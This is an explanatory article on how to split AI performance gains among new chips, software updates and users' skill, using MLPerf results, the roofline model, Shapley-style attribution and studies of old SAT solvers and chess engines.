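# How much of an AI performance gain comes from new hardware, from better software and from people learning to use the system

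## What can improve after a new chip or model is released

AI chips and models usually perform better a few months after release than on the first day. Part of the gain comes from the new product itself, part from improvements to the software around it, and part from people learning to use it. Most published figures combine the three.

One example is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked AI chips. In September 2025 the company entered it in MLPerf, a family of public speed tests that the industry consortium MLCommons organises. Each chip produced 2,907 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second when answering queries with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. Six months later, NVIDIA reports, the same type of chip produced 8,064 tokens per second with the same model.

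The GB300's initial lead over its predecessor, the GB200, was much smaller than the 177 percent gain of the next six months. In the September 2025 round, the GB200 reached 2,327 tokens per second per chip on this test, according to NVIDIA, which put the GB300 about 25 percent ahead. That lead reflects both the chips and the software each system had at the time.

The gain of 2.77 times compares entries of different sizes, since the 8,064 comes from an entry with eight chips and the 2,907 from one with all 72. Nebius, the cloud company that ran both of the later entries, gives the full cabinet's speed as 575,580 tokens per second in its announcement *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*. That is 7,994 per chip, which lowers the gain slightly to 2.75 times.

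NVIDIA attributes the gain to software, especially faster kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. Nebius also credits its own engineers' testing and tuning, and joint work with NVIDIA. Both can be right, and the score does not separate these contributions. The training tests are full-system tests that put models, software and hardware under load together, according to MLCommons (2026).

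The source of a performance gain matters because hardware, software and skill behave differently. A hardware gain comes all at once, when a buyer switches on the new machine, and only buyers get it. Software gains arrive over months, reach every owner of the chip who updates, and shrink as there is less waste left to remove. Gains from skill take staff time, stay with the team that has the skill, and can be lost when those people leave. Anyone who expects another 2.75x gain in the next six months is assuming that the chip still has as much idle capacity as it had at release, which is unlikely.

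### What the chip does and what the software does

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying them by other numbers. An AI chip is a processor that performs many of these multiplications at once. Most AI chips are GPUs, which were originally designed for graphics. Google's TPU is a different design for the same work.

A chip's specification gives its peak rate, the number of arithmetic operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data from its memory or results from other chips. In practice it does wait, so the delivered throughput, measured in tokens per second on a real job, is lower than the peak rate would allow. Engineers express the gap as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the peak rate that goes into arithmetic the model needs. If the peak rate would allow 1,000 tokens per second and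 the system trains on 340, the MFU is 34 percent.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that 128 NVIDIA H100 chips training a model the size of GPT-3 went from 34 to 54 percent of their peak computing speed in the twelve months after January 2024, through software improvements alone. At 54 percent, better software could make that job at most 1.85 times faster (1 ÷ 0.54) on the same chips in the same number format, and real systems never reach that limit.

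A chip processes short, less precise numbers faster than long ones, so each number format has its own peak rate. In the same tests, MFU was 39.5 percent in the 8-bit format FP8 and 54 percent in the 16-bit format BF16, yet FP8 used about a third less energy per token. MFU measures how close a chip comes to its peak rate in one format, so it's a poor way to rank different formats or chips.

Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Training sets the model's parameters by running it over huge amounts of text. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* describes the MLPerf training score as the time a system takes to bring a model to a specified quality. Inference uses the finished model, which generates one token at a time. When each user wants a fast reply, the chip can serve only small groups of requests together, so it spends more time loading parameters from memory than multiplying them.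 NVIDIA describes a technique that uses the idle arithmetic capacity to predict up to three further tokens and check them in parallel. How much such techniques can help depends on the job, which is one reason the GB300's six-month gain ranged from 1.21 to 2.77 times across two models and two ways of serving them.

The software stack between the model and the chip consists of drivers, libraries, compilers and the frameworks in which engineers write models. Programmers can speed up individual kernels, which sit near the bottom of the stack, or fuse several into one so that the chip does not have to write out intermediate results and read them back. NVIDIA also describes a method that reduces idle time between kernels by starting to set up the next one before the current one has finished. These changes make the model's answers faster and cheaper to produce, and are meant to leave their content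 the same.

A harness is the software between the model and the task, and unlike a kernel, it is meant to change the answers. The model by itself only turns input into output, usually text into text. In an AI product, the harness may search files, run code the model has written, pass back the error messages, keep notes between steps or make a second attempt.

### The two kinds of release

For a new chip, the result of interest is speed and cost. Cost can overturn a verdict on speed: Patel and Nishball put the total cost of owning a GB200, per chip, at about 1.6 times that of an H100, so a GB200 that ran a job 1.5 times as fast would be a worse buy. For a new model, the result is task performance, such as the share of programming problems it solves. The sources line up like this:

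| | New chip | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Speed and cost of a given job | Performance on tasks |
| The product itself | Specification: peak rate, memory, links to other chips | The trained model |
| Tooling | Software stack | Harness |
| People | Engineers' skill | Users' skill |

The parallel is useful, but a model's later gains are harder to bound than a chip's. A chip has a known peak rate, so engineers can calculate how far a system falls short of it. Nobody knows what a model would achieve with the best possible harness and user, so nobody can say that it is running at 54 percent of its peak.

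The two kinds of release also affect each other. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, NVIDIA's B200 chip was already in use, but the software stack had not yet been tuned for the new model. NVIDIA described early throughput per chip as "substantially lower than today's best" and claims that software then cut the model's cost per token to a fifth within two months. This is the seller's own figure and probably reflects a favourable setting, but it is plausible that a new model starts a new round of tuning, even on an old chip. A faster chip does not make an existing model more capable. Gains in capability come more slowly, through further steps such as training a bigger model on the new chip.

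### Better tools or better practice

A gain comes from tooling if anyone who installs the new version gets it, and from learning if only people who change what they do get it.

Lambda, another cloud company, provides a clear example of a gain from tooling. It upgraded a server with eight B200 chips from version 12.9 to version 13.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for programming its chips, and throughput on a small language model rose by up to 9 percent. A customer who knows nothing about kernels could expect a similar gain from the same upgrade.

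Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 tests include an example of a gain from learning. The model is too large for one H100, so engineers cut each layer into slices and give each chip one slice. Four slices run faster than eight, although eight is the obvious choice because H100s sit in servers of eight with fast links between them. The layers are 12,288 numbers wide, so eight slices leave each chip a strip of 1,536, which gives it too little arithmetic for the data it has to move, while four leave it 3,072. An engineer who knows this gets more performance from the same chips and software version, and installing updates won't necessarily correct the choice for one who doesn't.

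The test suggests a way to separate tooling gains from practitioner learning. An evaluator can run a job on the old software version, then install the new one and run the job again with nothing else changed. The difference in performance is the gain from tooling. An expert team then works on the same job with the new version, and any further improvement counts as practitioner learning. With models, measuring practitioner learning requires experiments on users, who differ from each other far more than servers do.

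Some gains are hard to classify. Dynamo, NVIDIA's program for spreading requests over many chips, can put the reading of a prompt and the writing of the answer on separate chips, so that operators can tune each phase on its own. The feature comes with the installation, but operators benefit only if they turn it on. By the test above, that makes the gain a learning gain, although NVIDIA's programmers did most of the work. Two users of the same chip can also get different results for reasons other than skill. Patel and Nishball report that an older H100 service from Google Cloud delivered 10 percent worse utilisation than average when training a model of about 70 billion parameters, and 15 to 20 percent worse on a model that activates only some of its parts for each token. Its customers may have been as skilled as anyone else, but they had rented a slower system.

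The border between better software and learning also moves, because techniques that once took expertise tend to become defaults. NVIDIA's engineers put new performance features into their own training framework, NeMo-Megatron, before those features reach PyTorch, the framework that many researchers prefer. Patel and Nishball want the delay cut to a month at most. Until a feature arrives, a PyTorch user has to switch frameworks or rebuild it by hand, which counts as learning. Afterwards, the user gets it through a software update. Automation also moves work from people to software. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report on a newer round of the training tests, says that coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) now monitor and adapt kernels, which used to take a specialist. A user's skill can also be built into the model. Users of early language models learned to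 ask for step-by-step working, and developers later trained reasoning models to produce it unasked.

Any split between tooling and learning needs a date and a software version. For the GB300, the faster kernels count as tooling once they are in a public release, and Nebius' own tuning counts as learning. The 2.75 can't be divided between them without a run at default settings to compare with the tuned one, and the two companies' accounts don't include a default run.

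### More chips and better training

Two other sources of improvement are often mistaken for the ones above. The simpler one is using more chips. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon*, a post on the spring 2025 round of MLPerf, reported that the GB200 NVL72 delivered up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 system on a large language model. But the GB200 system has 72 chips and the H200 system had eight. Dividing the 30-fold gain by the ninefold difference in chips leaves a little over threefold per chip. That is still a large gain, but treating the full 30 as the progress of one chip generation overstates it by a factor of nine.

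Dividing by the number of chips removes most of the error. Comparing systems of equal size is better, because large groups of chips lose some speed to coordination. Google reports 96 percent scaling efficiency for up to 4,096 of its TPUs, which is very good but still less than proportional. The cloud company CoreWeave compared systems of equal size by training the model DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips of NVIDIA's new Rubin generation and on 256 GB200s. CoreWeave calculated that the Rubin chips finished 2.7 times faster.

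Comparing performance per chip can also be unfair, since one chip can draw far more power than another. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists 2,300 watts for Rubin and 1,400 for the GB300, along with NVIDIA's claim that Rubin delivers 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance. Per watt of chip power, the ratio would be 1.5 to 2.3, which is the more useful range for an operator limited by power supply.

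Better training algorithms and data are harder to separate from the other improvements, partly because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls their effect "software progress". It defines this as the yearly fall in the training compute, the total arithmetic spent on training, that a given capability requires. Software progress reduces the arithmetic a model needs, through a better architecture or better training text. It has little to do with the software stack, which affects how fast the chip performs that arithmetic. Epoch AI's example is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute. Much of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and estimates of its speed, several-fold per year, have very wide error bars.

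Researchers put both kinds of gain on one scale by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from software progress, and they call the product effective compute. If a laboratory doubles its training compute while better software halves the compute it needs for a given capability, its effective compute grows fourfold, but only a factor of two comes from the additional compute. A comparison between two successive language models includes all of that software gain, while CoreWeave's comparison would leave it out because the closed division of MLPerf has every entrant train the same reference model.

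## How to split a gain between causes that depend on each other

Multiplying two gains together, as in effective compute, works only if each gain is the same size with or without the other. This is often untrue for a chip and its software. A new chip may have circuits that old software never uses, and new software may rely on features that the old chip lacks. Each upgrade then improves performance more when the other is present, so there is more than one correct answer for the percentage that came from hardware. Four measurements, one for each pairing of old or new chip with old or new software, are enough to show how these answers differ.

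### Filling in the table

An evaluator first fixes the task, such as generating text with one particular model, and the quality the output must reach. Without a fixed quality, software that gets faster by giving worse answers would count as an improvement. The measured gain can also depend heavily on the quality chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the training compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halved in less than one month.

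The evaluator then chooses a unit, usually speed, cost or a test score, and runs the task with all four combinations of old and new chip and old and new software. Everything else stays the same, including the number of chips. In this invented example, the unit is jobs per hour:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 100 | 140 |
| New chip | 150 | 420 |

The two upgrades together make the system 4.2 times as fast, raising its speed from 100 to 420 jobs per hour. The chip alone makes it 1.5 times as fast, and the software alone 1.4 times. If the upgrades were independent, both together would make it 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times as fast. The interaction factor is the actual speedup divided by this expected one, or 4.2 ÷ 2.1 = 2. An interaction this large could arise if the new chip had fast circuits for a short number format that only the new software used.

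The factor can also be below 1. If the new chip has faster memory and the new software needs less data from memory, both upgrades relieve the same bottleneck, so each adds less when the other is already in place.

The design also works for causes other than chips and software. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) applied it to image models and the prompts people write for them.

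### Splitting a speed gain

Independent speed gains multiply because each one acts on whatever speed the system already has. If a new chip performs every operation 1.5 times as fast and new software cuts the number of operations by a factor of 1.4, the job runs 2.1 times as fast, whichever upgrade comes first. Subtracting the speed before an upgrade from the speed after it gives a result that depends on the order. If the system starts at 100 jobs per hour, the chip adds 50 jobs per hour when it arrives before the software and 70 when it arrives afterwards, although it multiplies the speed by 1.5 both times.

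Logarithms solve the problem by turning multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.5 plus the logarithm of 1.4 equals the logarithm of 2.1, so a factor of 1.5 gets the same credit wherever it comes in the sequence. The shares are also the same whether the evaluator measures jobs per hour or hours per job, which isn't true of a split by subtraction.

In the example with interaction, the total gain is 4.2, and its natural logarithm is 1.435. If hardware comes first, the new chip runs the old software and raises the speed from 100 to 150. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so hardware's share is 28 percent of 1.435. If software comes first, the new chip runs the new software and raises the speed from 140 to 420. The logarithm of that factor of 3 is 1.099, so hardware's share is 77 percent.

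| | Gain from hardware | Hardware's share | Gain from software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counted first | 1.5 times | 28% | 2.8 times | 72% |
| Software counted first | 3 times | 77% | 1.4 times | 23% |
| Average of both orders | 2.12 times | 52% | 1.98 times | 48% |

The two orders give different splits because each assigns the whole interaction to whichever upgrade comes last. On the logarithmic scale, the interaction factor of 2 makes up 48 percent of the gain. Averaging the two orders assigns half of the interaction to each upgrade.

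This average is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each contributor's share is its average contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The method extends to more causes, but the work grows quickly. Splitting a gain between hardware, software and engineers' skill requires eight measurements and an average over six orders.

### Which order to use

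The right order depends on the decision, and the buyers and owners below don't need the average. A buyer who has to keep the old software for now gets 1.5 times the speed from the new chip, while one who already has the new software gets 3 times. Updating the software makes the old chip 1.4 times as fast and the new chip 2.8 times as fast. The GB300's gain of 2.75 times in six months came from new software on the new chip, so owners of an older chip can't expect the same from their updates.

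If the decision is about cost, the gain has to be measured in jobs done for the same money. Suppose the new chip costs 1.6 times as much to own, the ratio that Patel and Nishball estimated for the GB200 and the H100. For the money that buys 100 jobs on the old chip with old software, the new chip does 94 with old software and 263 with new. Hardware's average share of the gain falls from 52 to 29 percent, and a buyer with old software is better off keeping the old chip. The interaction factor is still 2, because the higher price applies to the new chip with either software and cancels out.

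*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) makes a similar distinction for chess programs. Running a new program on an old computer shows how much better it is at the job the old program was written for. Measuring how much compute the old program needs to match the new one on a modern computer includes both that improvement and the new program's adaptation to bigger computers.

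*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran a small test of this kind with two versions of the chess program Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over the same period, processors priced under $1,000 became about 8 times as fast. That makes five doublings from software and three from hardware, but the software figure includes any changes Stockfish's programmers made to suit faster processors. The test also covered only games of 30 seconds or less.

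The average is most useful for looking back over a long period in which both causes changed gradually, so neither order describes what happened. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses it because the effects in the paper's statistical model don't simply add up. The paper attributes 81 percent of the improvement in predicting text between a 2012 language model and GPT-3 to bigger models and more data, and 19 percent to better algorithms.

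Even the average depends on the unit. Ho and colleagues also expressed the progress from 2014 to 2023 in multiples of training compute, and estimated that compute itself contributed a factor of about a million and algorithms a factor of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of that progress. The difference between 19 and 42 percent comes partly from the models and years compared and partly from the unit, so any quoted share should come with its unit.

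### Scores near a ceiling

A test score needs different treatment because it can't go above 100 percent. Suppose an old system solves 60 percent of a set of problems, either upgrade alone raises this to 85 percent, and both together raise it to 95 percent. Each upgrade adds 25 percentage points if it comes first and only 10 if it comes second. Only 15 points are left to gain after the first upgrade, so the smaller second gain doesn't show that the upgrades interfere with each other.

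Evaluators usually fix this by converting scores to odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. The old system's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Either upgrade alone raises them to 5.7, and both together raise them to 19. Each upgrade multiplies the odds by 3.8 on its own and by 3.4 after the other, so their effects on the odds are almost independent. The evaluator can then split the logarithm of the odds in the same way as the logarithm of a speed.

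Converting accuracy to log-odds sometimes makes little difference to the split. Erdil and Besiroglu compared the image-recognition model ResNet-50 with the later ViT-e on both scales, and attributed 34.1 percent of the gain in accuracy and 32.7 percent of the gain in log-odds to better algorithms.

Odds don't help when a system scores 0% or 100%. The chess test was originally going to compare Stockfish with Rebel 6, a much older program, on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that Rebel is weaker but not by how much. In such cases the evaluator has to choose easier or harder tasks, or measure how much compute each program needs to reach the same score.

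Ratings can mislead even though they have no fixed ceiling. With 8 times the compute, the 2013 version of Stockfish narrowed its rating gap with the 2021 version by 189 points. That was half of the gap on a public list that compares many programs, but only 30 percent in the Stockfish team's own tests, in which versions of the program play each other.

### When one measurement is missing

The evaluator can often fill in only three of the four cells. Old software may not run on the new chip because it lacks the right drivers or depends on libraries that no longer work. New software may need more memory than the old chip has, or a number format that the old chip doesn't support.

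With only three of the four cells, the gain can be split in only one order. If the old software can't run on the new chip, the evaluator knows that the new software multiplied throughput by 1.4 on the old chip and that the new chip then multiplied it by 3. The interaction and the average of the two orders remain unknown. Assuming that the causes are independent amounts to making up the missing figure. In the example, it would put the new chip with old software at 300 jobs per hour (420 ÷ 1.4), twice the true value of 150. It's better to report the total, the order measured and why the fourth cell is missing.

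Adapting the old software to the new system can fill the gap, but the adapted version is partly new. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that researchers who rebuild old image-recognition models with current tools also get the faster kernels in today's libraries. This makes the old software's result look too good, so the estimate of software's contribution comes out too low.

### Grace's survey of six fields

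Grace (2013) made an influential early comparison of the two causes without using the table. Her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covered logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for between a third and half of the total.

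The survey's weakness is that Grace mostly had to rely on published records, in which hardware and software had changed together. She generally estimated how much hardware had contributed and subtracted that from the overall progress, so the amount left for software depends on how the hardware estimate was made. In the invented example, dividing the total of 4.2 by the chip's gain with old software leaves 2.8 for software, while dividing it by the chip's gain with new software leaves 1.4.

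Nearly all the progress on a Swedish list of chess ratings between 2007 and 2012 came in a single jump in 2008, when the association behind the list moved to faster computers and a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other lists that kept the same hardware also show a large jump, so the new program must have contributed, but the Swedish figures alone aren't enough to work out how much.

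Some of Grace's examples probably also overstate the gains from software. Her physics data came from a report that argued for large-scale simulation, and its writers had a reason to pick fields with fast progress. Grace acknowledges this and suggests that it would be better to obtain historical programs and run them on modern hardware.

### The time leap study

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran such a test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. The researchers ran three old solvers, from 1996, 2001 and 2003, and three modern ones, from 2016 and 2019, on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

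| | Old solvers, 1999 computer | Old solvers, 2019 computer | New solvers, 1999 computer | New solvers, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of problems solved | 26.3% | 40.0% | 46.8% | 95.5% |
| Problems solved by at least one of the three | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 |

The study compares old solvers on the new computer with new solvers on the old one. The new solvers did slightly better on average, but each group had 124 problems that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

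They don't calculate shares, but they report results for all four combinations of old and new solver and computer. Measured in percentage points, the new computer accounts for 20 percent of the average gain if it is counted first and 70 percent if it is counted second. The average of the two orders is 45 percent, or 47 percent in log-odds, so the two causes contribute almost equally on either scale. But 35 of the 69 points gained appeared only when both the solver and the computer were new, which the near-equal shares don't show.

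The size of this interaction varies greatly between pairs of programs. The oldest solver, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition for solvers, solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. For this pair, 115 of the 122 problems gained required both upgrades. For siege, from 2003, and Glucose, from 2016, the interaction accounts for only 26 of the 151 problems gained. Fichte and colleagues can't firmly explain MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer, but they suspect that its data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware contributed.

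The researchers used only solvers that run on a single processor core and limited each run to 512 megabytes of memory, so the new computer's extra cores and most of its memory stayed idle. This probably understates the contribution of hardware. They also used modern operating systems throughout and, where they had the source code, modern compilers. This may have helped the old solvers, which would understate the contribution of software.

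The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second, and they rejected recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. Even in the chosen set, new solvers on the new computer came close to the maximum, so harder problems might have shown a larger interaction. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other problems or solvers.

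Finding old software that still worked was difficult too. BerkMin, a well-known solver, wouldn't run on a modern system because it depended on an outdated library. The source code of siege, another solver, seems to be lost, so the researchers had to use a surviving compiled copy.

Some evidence suggests a similar interaction in AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains in training language models between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with training compute. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, much of what counts as software progress would have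 improved efficiency far less without bigger computers.

Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Modeling Progress in AI*. No two-by-two test can detect this effect, because the test counts those algorithms as software even if nobody could have developed them on the old machines.

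## Estimating what the chip itself can add

A buyer who can't yet test a new chip can estimate its contribution from the specification. Dividing the new chip's peak arithmetic rate by the old chip's isn't enough, because memory and the links between chips rarely improve at the same pace.

### Reading a specification

A chip's specification lists a separate peak rate for each number format, such as BF16, FP8 and the four-bit FP4. Memory capacity determines how large a model and how many users' requests fit on the chip, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read data from that memory. Link speed determines how fast chips exchange data. NVIDIA's fast link, NVLink, usually connects only the chips in one server or cabinet, so data for any other chip crosses a slower network.

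Most peak rates come in two versions. The dense rate applies to ordinary models. The sparse rate, usually twice as high, applies to models in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which lets the chip skip them. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet (2021) lists both rates side by side. NVIDIA's H100 page lists only the sparse rates, marked with an asterisk. The dense rates are half as high, according to a footnote in the H100 datasheet. A reader who misses the asterisk and divides the H100's sparse rate of 1,979 by the A100's dense rate of 312 gets a gain of 6.3 instead of 3.2.

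The table gives figures per chip, with peak rates in trillions of operations per second. For the GB200 and GB300, most figures are cabinet totals from NVIDIA's product pages divided by 72. The power figures come from NVIDIA's comparison of its recent chips.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| BF16, sparse | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
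| FP8, dense | none | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| FP8, sparse | none | 3,958 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| FP4, dense | none | none | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| FP4, sparse | none | none | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 186 | 278 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.04 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 |
| NVLink speed (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Chips typically joined by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

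Dividing each column by the one before it gives the ratios between generations:

| | H100 ÷ A100 | GB200 ÷ H100 | GB300 ÷ GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense or sparse | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| FP8, dense or sparse | n/a | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| FP4, dense | n/a | n/a | 1.5 |
| FP4, sparse | n/a | n/a | 1.0 |
| Memory capacity | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| NVLink speed | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
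| Chips joined | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Maximum power | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The GB300 improves on the GB200 only in dense FP4 speed, memory capacity and faster circuits for one step of the model's calculations. It has the same bandwidth as the GB200 and 1.5 times the dense FP4 speed, so its 25 percent lead in the September 2025 MLPerf round is plausible because it falls between those two ratios.

A newer chip can be slower in some formats. In INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, NVIDIA lists the GB300 cabinet at 24 quadrillion operations per second, against 720 quadrillion for the GB200. The GB300 figure works out to 333 trillion per chip, about half of the A100's dense rate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) describes the loss as a trade-off for faster FP4 circuits.

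### The roofline model

A higher peak rate helps only if the job does enough arithmetic for each byte it moves to or from memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, compare chips with the roofline model, which puts this into one formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The H100 can perform 989 trillion BF16 operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. A job therefore needs at least 295 operations per byte (989 ÷ 3.35) to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Jobs below this threshold are memory-bound, and jobs above it are compute-bound. The threshold is 153 for the A100 and 313 for the GB200.

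Training is usually compute-bound, because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each parameter for all of them. Suppose a layer has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters and the chip processes 8,192 tokens together:

- Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 275 billion operations.
- The parameters, inputs and outputs take up 168 million bytes at two bytes per number.
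- The job therefore performs about 1,640 operations per byte, far above the threshold of all three chips.

This arithmetic takes at least 0.88 milliseconds on the A100 and at least 0.28 milliseconds on the H100. The H100 is therefore up to 3.2 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two chips' peak rates.

Generating text for a single user is memory-bound, because the chip has to read every parameter again for each token. In BF16, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, takes up 13.4 GB in a 16-bit format. Reading it once per token limits the A100 to 152 tokens per second, the H100 to 250 and the GB200 to 597. The H100's peak arithmetic rate would be enough for about 74,000 tokens per second.

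The H100 is therefore up to 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in training but only up to 1.6 times as fast in generating text. From the H100 to the GB200, the two limits are almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.4 times, because NVIDIA raised bandwidth nearly as much as the peak rate. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Its bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s allows up to 1.4 times the H100's speed in generation, but its peak rate is the same, so it wouldn't speed up the training example.

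Operators can raise the number of operations per byte by serving many users together, because the chip then reads each parameter once for the whole group. But each request also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. For Llama 2 7B, the cache takes up 2.1 GB at about 4,000 tokens. After loading the model, an H100 has room for 31 such requests and a GB200 for 82. The chip must also read every cache for each new token, which limits total output to about 1,320 tokens per second on the H100 and 3,530 on the GB200. The GB200's advantage grows to 2.7 times, more than its advantage in either bandwidth or peak rate, because its larger memory holds more requests.

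Reading a user's prompt is more like training, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. A service with long prompts and short answers therefore gains more from a higher peak rate than one with short prompts and long answers.

The roofline model gives an upper limit, and it leaves out some work. A chip's peak rate counts only multiplication and addition, but attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, also needs exponentials. NVIDIA gives 4.5 trillion exponentials per second for the H100's generation, 5 trillion for the GB200's and 10.7 trillion for the GB300's. The GB200 is only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 at this step, so exponentials can keep the overall speedup below 2.5 times even if the chip is 2.5 times as fast at everything else.

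### From peak rate to delivered throughput

Training a large model also requires chips to exchange data. They can do this while they calculate, so the exchange adds no time as long as the calculation takes longer.

Suppose an old chip needs 90 milliseconds for the arithmetic in one training step and 60 for communication. If the two overlap perfectly, the step takes 90 milliseconds. A new chip with 3.2 times the peak rate and 1.5 times the link speed needs 28 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 40 for communication. The step then takes 40 milliseconds, so the new chip is only 2.25 times as fast, and its arithmetic circuits are idle about 30% of the time.

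Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. They trained Llama 2 models in BF16 on clusters of A100s and H100s, dividing the work in the best way they found for each chip. Utilisation (MFU) was 59.67 percent on the A100s and 40.77 percent on the H100s. The researchers attribute the fall to time the H100s spent waiting for communication, because their faster arithmetic finished before the data arrived. The peak arithmetic rate had more than tripled between the two chips, while NVLink speed had risen by only half.

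Multiplying each peak rate by its utilisation gives the arithmetic each chip delivered:

| | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 990 | 3.2 |
| Utilisation | 59.67% | 40.77% | 0.68 |
| Delivered (trillion operations per second) | 186 | 404 | 2.2 |

A forecast based on the peak rate would have overstated the H100's advantage on this job by almost half.

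Software may also explain part of the fall. Fernandez and colleagues used FlashAttention-2, a kernel for attention. According to Patel and Singh, it reaches 50 to 73 percent of the peak rate on the A100 but only about 35 percent on the H100. A later version makes better use of the H100. If the H100s had reached 54 percent of peak, as H100s did on a GPT-3-sized model after a year of software updates, they would have delivered 2.9 times the throughput of the A100s. That model was a different job, so 2.9 is only a rough guide, but a ratio of 2.2 is probably too low for an H100 with mature software.

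Utilisation doesn't have to fall with each generation. Fernandez and colleagues found that it rose from the V100, the A100's predecessor, to the A100. Between the two, link speed doubled while the peak rate grew 2.5 times, and the V100 lacked some of the optimised kernels available for the A100.

The number of chips matters too. When the researchers increased the number of H100s from 128 to 2,048 and kept the work per chip the same, throughput per chip fell by 37 percent, but power per chip fell by only 6 percent. Dividing the model's layers between chips, which makes exchanges across the whole cluster smaller, raised throughput on the 2,048 chips by 53 percent. A delivered ratio measured on a small cluster can therefore be wrong for a large one, even with the same chips and model.

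### Joining 72 chips

The GB200's NVLink connects 72 chips, compared with eight in an H100 server. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, put NVLink's speed at 900 GB/s in each direction, 18 times the 50 GB/s of the network that usually connects servers. NVLink also has shorter delays, which matters when chips exchange results many times for every token.

Large models benefit most from a fast link between many chips, particularly mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1. These models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts across 72 chips, so each chip holds fewer of them and reads less from memory. The chips must then send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, which is practical only over a fast link.

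Comparing the GB200 with the B200 helps estimate the effect of the larger group, because the two chips belong to the same generation but the B200 usually sits in servers of eight. The B200 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 and 90 percent of its peak rate in BF16. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the two on DeepSeek-R1, using a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200 had almost no advantage and cost more per token.

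The advantage disappears because higher speeds require smaller groups of users. Patel and colleagues explain that the work then fits on eight chips, so connections to the other 64 no longer help. In the middle of the range of commercial DeepSeek-R1 services they list, each user gets about 35 tokens per second, much closer to the speed where the GB200 did well.

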